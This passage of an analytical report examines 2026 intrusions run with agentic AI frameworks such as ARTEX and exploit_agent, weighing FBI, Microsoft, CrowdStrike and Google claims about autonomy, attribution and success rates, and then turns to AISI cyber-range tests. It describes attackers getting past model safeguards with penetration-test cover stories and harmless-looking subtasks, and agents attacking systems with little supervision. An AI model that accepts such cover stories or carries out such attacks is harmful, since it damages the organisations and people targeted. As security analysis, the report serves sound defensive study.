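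In early November, the security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX web consoles on the open internet. The FBI thinks many more are hidden behind firewalls or in private networks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a larger count of 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. That count covers nearly six months of internet scans and presumably includes consoles that have since gone offline, so the difference between the two counts is not evidence of fivefold growth in a few weeks.

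About 90 percent of the known consoles appeared after ARTEX was officially withdrawn. The news coverage may have attracted more users than the withdrawal deterred. Some users were researchers and professional testers, but as with the 21 CyberStrikeAI servers, no one can tell them apart from criminals by scanning.

### A goal in plain language

An ARTEX user writes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them against the target. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes how a main agent in the Vapor Panda campaign handed work to planners and workers, which recorded what they learned in a shared graph. The design resembles the combination of Hexstrike and a memory system that Google reported in May.

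The FBI calls these programs "super intelligence (SI) agents", which makes ARTEX sound more advanced than it is. The term comes from a Trump administration executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), and the bureau uses it in place of "artificial intelligence".

ARTEX has no model of its own. The user connects it to one from an AI company, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. ARTEX can therefore become more capable whenever a better model comes out, without any change to the framework. As with Hexstrike, a ban by one AI company achieves little, because the user can switch to another company's model.

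The FBI writes that ARTEX requires little human interaction once the user has set the goal, but attackers may still direct it more closely. Vapor Panda's operator kept giving the agents instructions during the campaign.

### Why attackers chose cheap Chinese models

Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to the FBI, attackers use these models because they are capable for their low price and show no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as a penetration test.

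Price matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the framework sends much of the accumulated record back to the model at every step. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually bill. For that one victim, the tokens would cost $1,400 at $1 per million, or $14,000 at $10 per million. A government could pay either sum, but a person working alone might not want to.

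Greig summarises a study in which Amazon found several Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal login details for AI services on a large scale. The groups used the stolen keys to run the model that searched for more keys, so they got their AI access for free. Attackers who do this care less about price, but they depend on whichever services their victims use.

The missing guardrails may have been just as important. To get past Claude's safeguards, GTG-1002 had to combine its cover story with tasks small enough to look harmless. If the FBI is right about DeepSeek's Flash models, the cover story alone was enough. Banning the account, the usual countermeasure, is also harder when the customer is anonymous. CrowdStrike believes the South Korean hacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek may not have known who was using its model.

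### The South Korean break-ins

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the break-ins to late September and early October. The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays a BleepingComputer article, reports that the attacks exposed personal data and credit card information and in some cases caused outages. According to the FBI, the attacker took data on about 67,000 people.

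Like several attackers in the earlier cases, the hacker had left working files open to the internet. Among them, CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and Claude Code session histories and memory files. The targets in these files overlapped with the institutions named in earlier news reports about the breaches, so CrowdStrike linked the files to the breaches with high confidence. Few other cases tie ARTEX to a specific theft so directly.

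The hacker ran ARTEX on a DeepSeek model and ran further sessions in Claude Code with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, writes that the hacker used Claude, but at least some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM or Grok. As in Hunt.io's June case, it is unclear whether a Claude model was involved.

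How much the hacker did personally is also unclear. Somebody chose the banks and worked with two sets of agents, which suggests more involvement than only setting a goal. The hacker's role was probably somewhere between directing each step and giving approval at a few points.

During its analysis, CrowdStrike found personal details that point to a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). But it cannot confirm that this person is the hacker (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). The details could belong to someone whose identity or account the hacker used. CrowdStrike still calls the attacker "unknown" in the title of its report.

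The motive is uncertain too. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny reports that the hacker's files contained no specific plan to make money. Both can be true, because a thief can steal credit card data before looking for a buyer. Still, the FBI seems to base its description more on the choice of victims than on anything the hacker wrote.

### ConnectWise and the 2,250 tenants

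ConnectWise sells software that companies use to manage their own or their customers' computers. In October 2026 an attacker took control of several of the identities that its cloud applications, including a backup service, use to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 systems. A backup service needs access to a customer's data to copy it, and an attacker who controls the service's identity can try to use that access for other purposes. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches customers through their supplier.

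Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group has been stealing data since 2021, usually by guessing passwords or attacking internet-facing applications. By September 2026, it was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations in fields such as defence, energy, finance and law.

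In *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, Kapko (2026) reports that Microsoft found Storm-0940 had used the framework to "reach" over 2,250 tenants, trying to sign in 2,900 times a minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The FBI wrote in its alert that the compromise had "enabled access" to this many tenants, which sounds like 2,250 break-ins.

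That reading is almost certainly wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) gives 2,250 as the number of tenants where the group *attempted* to sign in. The FBI seems to have changed its wording too, because the version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, refers to "attempted sign-ins". The number is therefore a count of targets, like the thirty organisations in the GTG-1002 case.

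Microsoft, quoted in Greig (2026), *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, says that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access to cloud systems "at many organizations". This refers to the group's whole campaign since September, not only to ConnectWise's customers. Once inside, the hackers explored the systems, collected login details and tried to gain higher permissions to take more data, so they reached at least the foothold and privilege escalation stages.

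An ordinary script can match the rate of 2,900 attempts per minute, which is enough to try each tenant once in about 47 seconds. The agents were probably more useful once they were inside, since every organisation has different accounts, permissions and data.

### Vapor Panda's eleven days

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that the company has known since 2021 but had never before seen use AI tools. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

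The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists targets of intelligence value: foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields including semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. CrowdStrike also saw password guessing and similar attempts to get in at 12 or more others.

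Vapor Panda broke into nine of more than 200 targets, a success rate of less than 5 percent, compared with about 13 percent for GTG-1002. The two rates are hard to compare, because CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins and Vapor Panda may have needed more than 11 days for the difficult targets. But nine break-ins in that time can be a very good result for a group that wants access to foreign ministries.

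Transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike show the operator giving the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points, so this case falls under execution with human approval at a few points. The agents targeted several organisations at the same time and tried another approach when one failed. At a pharmaceutical company, they exploited a flaw in a web application and went on to gain an administrator account for the whole enterprise.

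In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a file from the organisation's mail server, dated 2022, which contained authentication keys the agents could not have found themselves. An agent could still use these keys to read mailboxes, so the organisation had probably never replaced them. The agent then reached the internal network by combining settings from one user's e-mail with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

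Spy agencies and criminals have collected a lot of such old material, most of which nobody has had time to try out. An agent can test it with little effort. Having this untested material may help established groups more than any skill the model has, and a beginner who downloads ARTEX doesn't get it.

CrowdStrike believes that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually, but sees no wholesale change in the group's mission of gaining access to networks.

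### Which states, and according to whom

Companies named all the state-linked groups identified so far, and all of the groups are Chinese. Microsoft named Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike named Vapor Panda. Amazon referred to "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" without naming them. In the summary of its November alert, the FBI mentions only "a variety of malicious cyber actors", and Skinner notes that the bureau named no individuals or groups when it issued a second warning on 5 December.

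CrowdStrike treats the group it found and the one Microsoft found as separate, although both have been active since 2021, adopted ARTEX in the same autumn, and targeted defence companies, semiconductor makers and think tanks. It took the two cases as a sign that ARTEX was becoming popular among China-linked groups. CrowdStrike does see an overlap between Vapor Panda and Earth Estries, a group that Trend Micro tracks.

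Press reports describe both groups as state hackers. According to Kapko and IntelFusions, Microsoft assesses that Storm-0940 is *aligned* with the Chinese state, although Microsoft also used the term "nation-state campaign" in the title of its report. CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda as based in China and classes it among groups that carry out targeted intrusions, which it separates from criminal groups. The long histories of both groups make these attributions stronger than those in the Taiwan and SecFlow cases, where investigators had little more than language and targets. As with CyberStrikeAI, the tool's Chinese origin doesn't strengthen the attributions.

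Criminals also use ARTEX. Besides the theft of AI keys, Amazon found a campaign that used live deepfakes to try to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, concluded that such frameworks had progressed from experiments to sustained operations "that run with minimal human intervention". Vapor Panda's transcripts fit the description of sustained operations better than that of minimal human intervention.

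### Three hours, a lot of noise and some blocked attacks

The most widely repeated figure in the FBI's alert is that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI took the figure from Microsoft, whose investigators saw this in several of Storm-0940's attacks on cloud systems. Much of the alert is compiled from companies' published research, and it does not independently confirm this figure.

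The three hours run from when the group first targeted an organisation to when it gained privileged access, before any large theft of data. The figure is more informative than the 13 minutes at the internet provider, which Microsoft could only count from the first command it recovered. But it describes the fast cases. Most of the targeting failed, so a typical attack with ARTEX did not gain privileged access at all. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) says in its headline that hackers use the tool to break into networks in under three hours, which makes the exceptional result sound routine.

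Defenders should still plan for the fast cases. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would find that an intruder had held administrator rights for most of the night.

ARTEX tries many things in quick succession. The FBI calls the resulting traffic "forensically noisy", meaning that it leaves many traces and is likely to set off alarms. A careful human spy avoids this, sometimes by waiting weeks between steps. But the FBI is concerned that an ARTEX attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. An alarm is therefore of limited use unless a person or program can act on it immediately.

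The alert covers activity from reconnaissance to exfiltration, and some stages went better than others. During lateral movement, the FBI says, the AI agents tried to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage an organisation's accounts, but endpoint protection blocked them. This security software runs on individual computers and watches for suspicious behaviour. It apparently blocked the agents' steps because they were familiar, even though a language model had chosen them.

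This does not mean that such software stops ARTEX in general, because the FBI does not give the number of attempts or organisations involved, and Vapor Panda's agents obtained powerful accounts elsewhere. The group's operator also had the agents check which machines had protection, so if an organisation has installed it on most of its computers, the intruder may be on one of the others.

The FBI also writes that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services, and applications that departments have set up on their own. Human attackers know about these too, but examining hundreds of them is tedious. In one network, the agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in the directory of accounts and computers.

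The FBI's belief that ARTEX turns people with "minimal technical expertise" into capable intruders is less certain. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had years of experience before they used it. The South Korean hacker may be a better example, but little is known about their skills. The FortiGate attacker's failures are evidence against the FBI's view, though the models of autumn 2026 were better than those of the previous winter.

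### Confirmed use and suspicion

CrowdStrike has the hacker's files from the South Korea case and transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign, so the evidence for both is good. Microsoft's attribution of the ConnectWise attack is credible because the attacker was signing in to Microsoft's own systems.

ARTEX's role in Japan is less clear. Greig writes that ARTEX had been "implicated" in attacks on Japanese and South Korean financial institutions and that this caused national scandals in both countries. Investigators found ARTEX in attacks on Japanese companies, but the three attackers in Trend Micro's study used AI to very different degrees, and it would be a mistake to attribute every Japanese data leak that autumn to ARTEX.

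*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that by November the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It names ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI, Hexstrike and CyberStrikeAI as examples of the frameworks involved but does not break the incidents down by tool. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

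Greig also points to recent incidents at several federal departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice. Their timing alone is not enough to connect them with CISA's statement or to establish that agents were involved, because many ordinary attacks happened in the same months.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX, AI or cyberattacks. The FBI had published its alert on the second day of the disruptions, which invited speculation about a link.

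The second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Unlike the November alert, it draws on reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations. The FBI acknowledges that different frameworks behave alike and explains how to tell ARTEX apart. Some attacks leave the word "artex" in a victim's records, which identifies the tool. Speed and quick retries could come from almost any agent, so many victims will know that an automated tool attacked them but not which one.

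### Should anyone publish such tools?

ARTEX's developer argues that the tool was meant for authorised tests and that people who commit crimes with it are responsible for them. Most security researchers would accept this argument about blame, because makers of older testing tools have always relied on it, but it does not settle whether publishing the tool was a good idea. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* examines similar agents, such as Strix and PentAGI, and finds that they make it easier to discover and exploit weaknesses and that attackers are repurposing them.

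Defenders also have a real use for the software, and the FBI's December warning supports this. According to the warning, conventional penetration tests take place only occasionally and measure how well an organisation withstands attackers who work at human speed. The bureau recommends automated testing as a supplement. It does not suggest ARTEX for this purpose, but a small town or hospital can follow the advice only if someone offers such tools cheaply or for free.

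CISA judges that the frameworks add speed and scale but no new techniques. If that is right, defenders can use them to find the same weaknesses as attackers, and just as fast, but cannot necessarily fix them as fast. Replacing an old system may take months, while an intruder can exploit the flaw the same afternoon. Attackers therefore benefit first, although defenders benefit for longer because a repaired flaw stays closed. That is an argument for giving defenders access first, whereas publishing on GitHub gives it to everyone at once.

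Supporters of open release can also argue that withholding one tool changes little because attackers have many alternatives. GTG-1002 built its own framework in 2025, and the attacker at the internet provider switched from CyberStrikeAI to a copy of ARTEX within weeks. Yet the alternatives exist because many developers chose to release their tools, and even capable groups seem to benefit. Vapor Panda had spied for more than five years without any AI tools that CrowdStrike noticed, and then started using a free one.

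As a compromise, developers could give such frameworks only to testers whose identity and purpose they have checked. This would inconvenience students and independent researchers, and some copies would leak. A paid edition could work this way only if the seller checks its customers, and the FBI lists ARTEX PRO among the sources from which attackers can still obtain the software. The checks would have to come before the first release. ARTEX was public for roughly ten weeks, which gave anyone who wanted a copy enough time to make one.

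The present evidence favors caution, because the harm from ARTEX is documented and the benefit is mostly assumed. But the benefit may be underreported, since a company that uses ARTEX to find and fix a vulnerability has no reason to tell anyone, while the theft of a customer database makes the news.

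## Criminal groups that left agents to work with little or no supervision

Vapor Panda's operator had to keep giving the ARTEX agents instructions. Other attackers in 2026 tried to avoid that work. A Chinese-speaking fraud group, UAT-10147, had AI write guides and scripts for its break-ins. An unidentified thief set agents to collect thousands of login details and left them to handle problems on their own. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that attackers had used a system it calls exploit_agent to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement. Google said it had never seen this before. Many headlines suggested that the system had automated more of an attack than Google claimed, and people still had to set it up.

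### UAT-10147 and its search fraud

Cisco's Talos researchers discovered UAT-10147 in early 2026, when they saw a compromised computer communicating with a download server. CyberInsider reports that the attackers had accidentally left the server's files open to the internet. The files included malware, scripts and a list of about 170,000 web addresses. The targets were government agencies, universities, media organisations, and technology and gaming companies in countries such as Brazil, Canada, China and Vietnam.

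The group steals data and makes money from search fraud. It takes over web servers, shows fake pages to search engines to manipulate their rankings, and sends malicious code to some human visitors. Government and university servers may be attractive targets partly because search engines tend to rank their pages highly.

Vietnam was a particular target. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE* describes a fraud tool that watches for visits from Cốc Cốc, a Vietnamese search engine. The campaign name that the attackers set in another program contains a Chinese insult for elderly Vietnamese people. That name is better evidence that the group speaks Chinese than the Chinese notes in its fraud software, because some of that software came from a supplier who also serves other criminals. Talos links several of the components, with medium confidence, to a developer known as "xshen".

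Talos does not connect the group to a government. The fraud tools are strong evidence of a financial motive, since search rankings are of little use in espionage.

### Guides, scripts and malware written with AI

The group used AI mainly after a break-in. Talos found two AI tools for security testing, PentestGPT and DeepAudit, on the group's servers, along with guides and scripts that a model had written. The scripts checked whether an attack had worked, handled errors, planted web shells and sent reconnaissance data back to the group. One guide contained details from a real intrusion, so the attackers had evidently used it for more than practice.

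Cisco Talos assesses with moderate-to-high confidence that UAT-10147 belongs to a new class of criminals who use agents to make advanced techniques repeatable and partly automatic. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that Talos researcher Joey Chen contrasted this with the usual practice of asking AI for simple scripting help. The Talos newsletter *Is cyber missing the marque* goes further, describing the group as using agents to "orchestrate" its operations inside compromised servers.

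The recovered files are good evidence that a model wrote much of the material the group used, but weaker evidence that a model decided what to do next, because a person can follow a written guide or start a finished script. UAT-10147's use of AI therefore falls somewhere between taking a model's advice and directing a model's actions step by step, making it the least autonomous of the three cases.

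The group also had its own backdoor for Windows and Linux, and a rootkit, which is a program that hides an intruder from the computer's owner and security software. Talos has medium confidence that an AI model and a skilled person wrote the rootkit together. The comments in its code begin with a feature list that resembles a product description, then explain basics that a specialist would know. In one place the code includes three methods for the same job, where a human programmer would probably have picked one.

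AWS reasoned similarly about the FortiGate attacker's scripts. Such signs are suggestive, but some people also write tidy, over-explained code. The attackers had also compiled a few of their tools in a folder named "AI", which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

### At most 61 confirmed break-ins

Talos returned to the group's server in December. Chen (2026) reports in *Countering AI with AI* that the server held 6,360 files, including target lists and records of scans of 656,857 systems worldwide. Much of the activity focused on the Asia-Pacific region. About 20,000 systems were of high interest to the group.

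Chen found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files, about 3 percent of the total, and mixed or inconclusive signs in the rest. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the group relied on AI, because many of the files were password lists, logs and other material that nobody writes by hand, and a single script can scan hundreds of thousands of systems.

Talos also used language models to analyse the files. Ordinary programs first reduced about 15 gigabytes of data to a one-megabyte summary and separated confirmed events from unconfirmed successes reported by the attackers' scanners. The models then summarised scripts, matched them with their logs and built timelines, and researchers checked the results against the original files. According to Chen, the models described events well, but their conclusions about the attackers' intentions and about which files AI had written needed much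 more human review. The count of 209 is therefore one of the less certain figures in the study.

ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* lists the break-ins that Talos could confirm. The attackers ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used one website management program, and on 18 Windows servers. They also got past the login of a second management program on 19 more servers, and the logs show that they could run commands and change passwords on six of these.

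Even if no server appears twice, the total is 61 out of more than 650,000 systems, or fewer than one in 10,000. The attackers may only have scanned many of those systems, so this figure doesn't measure how often their attacks failed. The figure of 24 out of 13,028, or about 0.2 percent, comes closer to doing so. Talos found limited evidence that the attackers kept their access.

These rates are far below the roughly 13 percent that GTG-1002 achieved, but search fraud can use almost any web server, whereas a spy agency wants access to a particular ministry or company. Scanning another 100,000 servers takes little effort, so a few dozen successes may have been enough to make it worthwhile.

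The software makers had already fixed every flaw the group successfully exploited. AI contributed to some of the successes, since the attack on the second management program used public code that a model had modified. The group's password guessing and its attempts on many other products reached far more systems but had few confirmed results.

Talos also reconstructed an attack on a Vietnamese government server that stores geographic data. The attackers tried several ways in, but Talos could confirm only one success, the download of two data packages that revealed user names and computer names. The attackers then used these names to guess passwords. A separate ten-day attempt to break an encryption key failed.

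In August, Talos called UAT-10147 "highly capable" and focused mostly on the group's malware. The December study presents the same group as an example of the limits of AI-assisted attacks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because skilled programmers may still fail against patched servers. But anyone who read only the August reports would probably have expected more than a few dozen confirmed break-ins.

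### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, another attacker gave agents more freedom. The attacker wanted to steal credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to identify themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the case in a September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its systems. There the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, instructions for the agents, and playbooks, text files that described how to do the work. The agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected credentials. Without an operator, they fixed errors and changed the internet addresses they used.

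Google said the attackers had completed "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the attackers took thousands of third-party credentials, which did not belong to the organisation whose cloud they had taken over.

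The person behind the campaign supplied the cloud access, the goal and the text files. The playbooks existed before the campaign started, so the six hours probably do not include the time spent writing them, and do not appear to include the first break-in either. But the attacker can reuse the playbooks, so the next campaign may need even less human work.

The preparation also differed. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, whereas here an existing chatbot and some written instructions were enough. Many more people can write instructions than can build such software, although writing a useful playbook still requires knowing how cloud systems work and what is worth stealing from them.

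"Thousands of credentials" is a count of stolen items, not of the organisations that lost them. One careless company can expose hundreds of keys, and some of the credentials may have expired or opened nothing of value. The theft may still have been serious, but the number cannot be compared with the nine organisations that Vapor Panda broke into.

The attack traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, which made it look legitimate. Other victims who checked their records would have seen traffic from a normal organisation's cloud and might have blamed its owner. Google's Mandiant investigators were able to trace the campaign because they had evidence from the intrusion itself, which an AI company that sees only the conversations with its model would not have had.

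Google suspects a financial motive but has not named the attacker. The suspicion is reasonable because criminals sell credentials in bulk, though spies also collect them.

On the scale of autonomy, this case is execution with human approval at a few points, near the unattended end of that category. The agents seem to have needed no one once they had started, but they did not get into the cloud on their own. Otto writes that, until November, Google described attackers as using AI mainly to speed up work that people still directed.

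### exploit_agent and the French websites

The November report described exploit_agent, a system that Google had found on an exposed server. It examined software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and launched them at computers whose owners had not yet installed the updates. Its agents ran partly on leading AI companies' models and partly on models that the attackers hosted themselves. No company could cut off the self-hosted models, so a ban would have affected only part of the system.

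The server also contained victims' data. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, writes that the operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into. Without that number, or the number of attempts, we cannot compare the system's success with that of UAT-10147 or Vapor Panda.

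Google calls the users Russian-speaking because the code contains Russian comments. One comment, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation" there rather than in a chat. This sounds a lot like a coding assistant's advice to its user. If a model wrote it, the comment is probably in Russian because the user had been giving instructions in Russian, which would still point to a Russian speaker.

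Google did not name a group or a state. The evidence Otto reports fits crime somewhat better than espionage, because one of the scripts on the server erased other attackers' web shells, and criminals who profit from compromised websites have an obvious reason to remove competitors. But a spy might also want sole access to a server, and French media would interest several governments.

The victims of exploit_agent would have been safe if they had installed the updates in time, but it gave them less time to do so. The case does not show that AI can break into well-maintained systems. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers in general were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale.

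According to Google's report, attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, twice the monthly figure from earlier in 2026 and well above the 2025 average of eight a month. The increase is not evidence that exploit_agent succeeded, because zero-days are flaws for which no fix existed, and exploit_agent worked from fixes. The report also describes hundreds of supposed attack programs that appeared within days after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them, so a system that launches everything it writes may fail most of the time.

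### What "fully automated" covers

Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran without a person at any stage of the intrusion. But the sentence he quotes from Google refers to attackers using such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers only two of the seven stages of an intrusion, reconnaissance and initial access.

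The server also held tools for the later stages of an attack, including scripts for searching a victim's network, guessing passwords and planting web shells. Their presence doesn't show whether exploit_agent ran them itself or a person did so after the system had found a way in. The broad version of the claim is justified if exploit_agent ran them; otherwise, only the first half of the attack was automatic. The stolen data proves that some attacks succeeded, but it could have been obtained either way.

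Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026) quotes a statement from Google that attackers were doing all this "without human involvement". It also reports that Google's analysts had raised the threat to "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two statements can be reconciled by distinguishing an operator from a person "in the loop", whose decision the system has to wait for before it continues. Someone who starts the system, pays for the models and comes back later for the results is an operator but is outside the loop.

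People probably still did three jobs. Someone had to put the system together and give it access keys, perhaps with an AI model's help. Someone probably also limited the targets. The data on the server pointed to French websites in three sectors, but a system that attacks any computer with a certain flaw should produce victims in many countries, since the same software runs everywhere. And someone presumably planned to sell or use the stolen data, though Google has not reported what happened to it.

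"Fully automated" malware has also existed since the 1980s in the form of worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer and break into machines without human direction. But a worm carries attacks that a person wrote in advance, and it stops being useful once owners have fixed the flaws those attacks exploit. Unlike a worm, exploit_agent wrote its own attacks, and it could keep doing so as long as software makers kept publishing updates. That new ability deserves attention even if people handled everything after the break-in.

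Otto's article cites nobody outside Google who has examined the server. For now, the best outside evidence on whether the system could have worked as described comes from a similar case.

### An earlier attempt that failed

In May 2026, the lone Chinese-speaking hacker known as "knaithe", whom Unit 42 found using DeepSeek and Hermes, left the model to attack systems by itself. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's security operations centre (RSOC), describes how the hacker sent the agent one instruction over Telegram and left it to work. The agent looked for possible victims, decided that its first idea would produce hardly any, and compared how widely other products were used. It then chose a new target that looked more promising.

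This agent had more freedom to choose its targets than exploit_agent seems to have had. It also accidentally revealed the campaign when it started a file server that exposed its own working directory.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the campaign did not fully compromise any of its intended targets. Unit 42 found that the agent had started attacks without human intervention, but that the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. It still considered the agent's workflow proof of a working end-to-end autonomous capability.

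An agent had already attempted an attack without supervision months before Google's announcement, so exploit_agent was not the first to try. Google can still be right if it means the first agent to succeed, but that depends largely on whether the stolen data on the server came from the agents or from a person who finished the attack, as knaithe did.

### CAIRN, PentAGI and a modified Claude Code

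In the same report, Google described attackers who used public frameworks. Matthews writes that CAIRN appeared in intrusions against the American aerospace industry, while a tool based on PentAGI only scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

Four days earlier, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) had described attackers who used CAIRN to break into organisations autonomously. The choice of targets looks more like espionage than crime, because civil society groups rarely have much money to steal. Google and Unit 42 may have seen the same attackers, because aerospace and defence overlap, but two separate groups could just as easily have downloaded the same free program.

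InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) ("Google warned of the emergence of fully autonomous cyberattacks using AI") adds that hackers with suspected links to North Korea used a modified version of Claude Code to spread malware. As in other cases involving Claude Code, the program's name does not indicate which company's model it used.

Google also mentioned a China-linked group that was building its own framework. This group and the suspected North Koreans are reasons not to treat unattended agents as a speciality of criminals. Criminals may have been quicker to accept the risk. A noisy agent that attacks the wrong server is a nuisance to a thief with thousands of other targets, but it could ruin an operation that a spy agency has prepared for months. Otto's article describes the new tools as trading stealth for speed, which suits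 thieves better than spies.

### Google's change of judgement

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no breakthrough by state-backed hackers or propaganda campaigns. In September it wrote that attackers were increasingly giving agents goals and tools so the agents could carry out several stages of an operation with far less human direction. In November it said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

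The change was less sudden than the dates suggest. The September report covered April to June, so the events behind the two reports may be more than two months apart. Google also learned about exploit_agent by luck, from a server that the system's users had failed to protect. More careful attackers could have run a similar system earlier without anyone noticing, so the first unattended attack may have happened before the first one Google found.

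Google also had a commercial interest in the announcement. Mancini reports that Google presented AI Threat Defense, which combines Gemini with several of its security services, as its response. Hultquist said that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the narrow sentence about finding and exploiting flaws rather than on the slogan, but it is no reason to think that Google invented the case, and the advice may well be sound.

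Google's forecasts are more cautious than the slogan. InternetUA, relaying a BleepingComputer article, reports that Google expects relatively simple attacks with little or no human involvement to appear within three months, and more complex ones, in which agents handle almost the entire intrusion, to spread within six. Predicting the first kind for early 2027 would be odd if exploit_agent had already completed a whole attack by itself in 2026. Google may have meant that such attacks would become common, or exploit_agent may have automated only the break-in and left the rest to a person.

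## How far AI agents get in simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. Testers can record every command an agent runs there, make sure that nobody helps it, and repeat the attack as often as their budget allows. After a real intrusion, investigators have to reconstruct the agent's part from whatever the attacker left behind, and they can rarely tell how often a person helped. Most of the results below come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 a model completed a full attack on one of AISI's ranges for the first time. By December, two models had broken through its hardest range in every run that finished.

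### How a range test works

Many tests of hacking skill use "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. These tasks measure one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine dozens of steps on many machines and recover when a step fails.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as expert-built networks of machines, services and flaws, arranged in a chain of attacks. The model starts with access to the network, so these ranges mostly test what an agent can do once inside.

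AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model runs in a loop with tools, as in the real cases. A stuck agent could keep trying forever, so testers limit each run. For The Last Ones, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Other testers limit the number of actions or the time.

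Testers also run each model several times, often ten, because it may take a different route and fail at a different step each time. They can then report the average number of steps it completed, or the share of runs in which it completed them all.

### Two scores from the same ten runs

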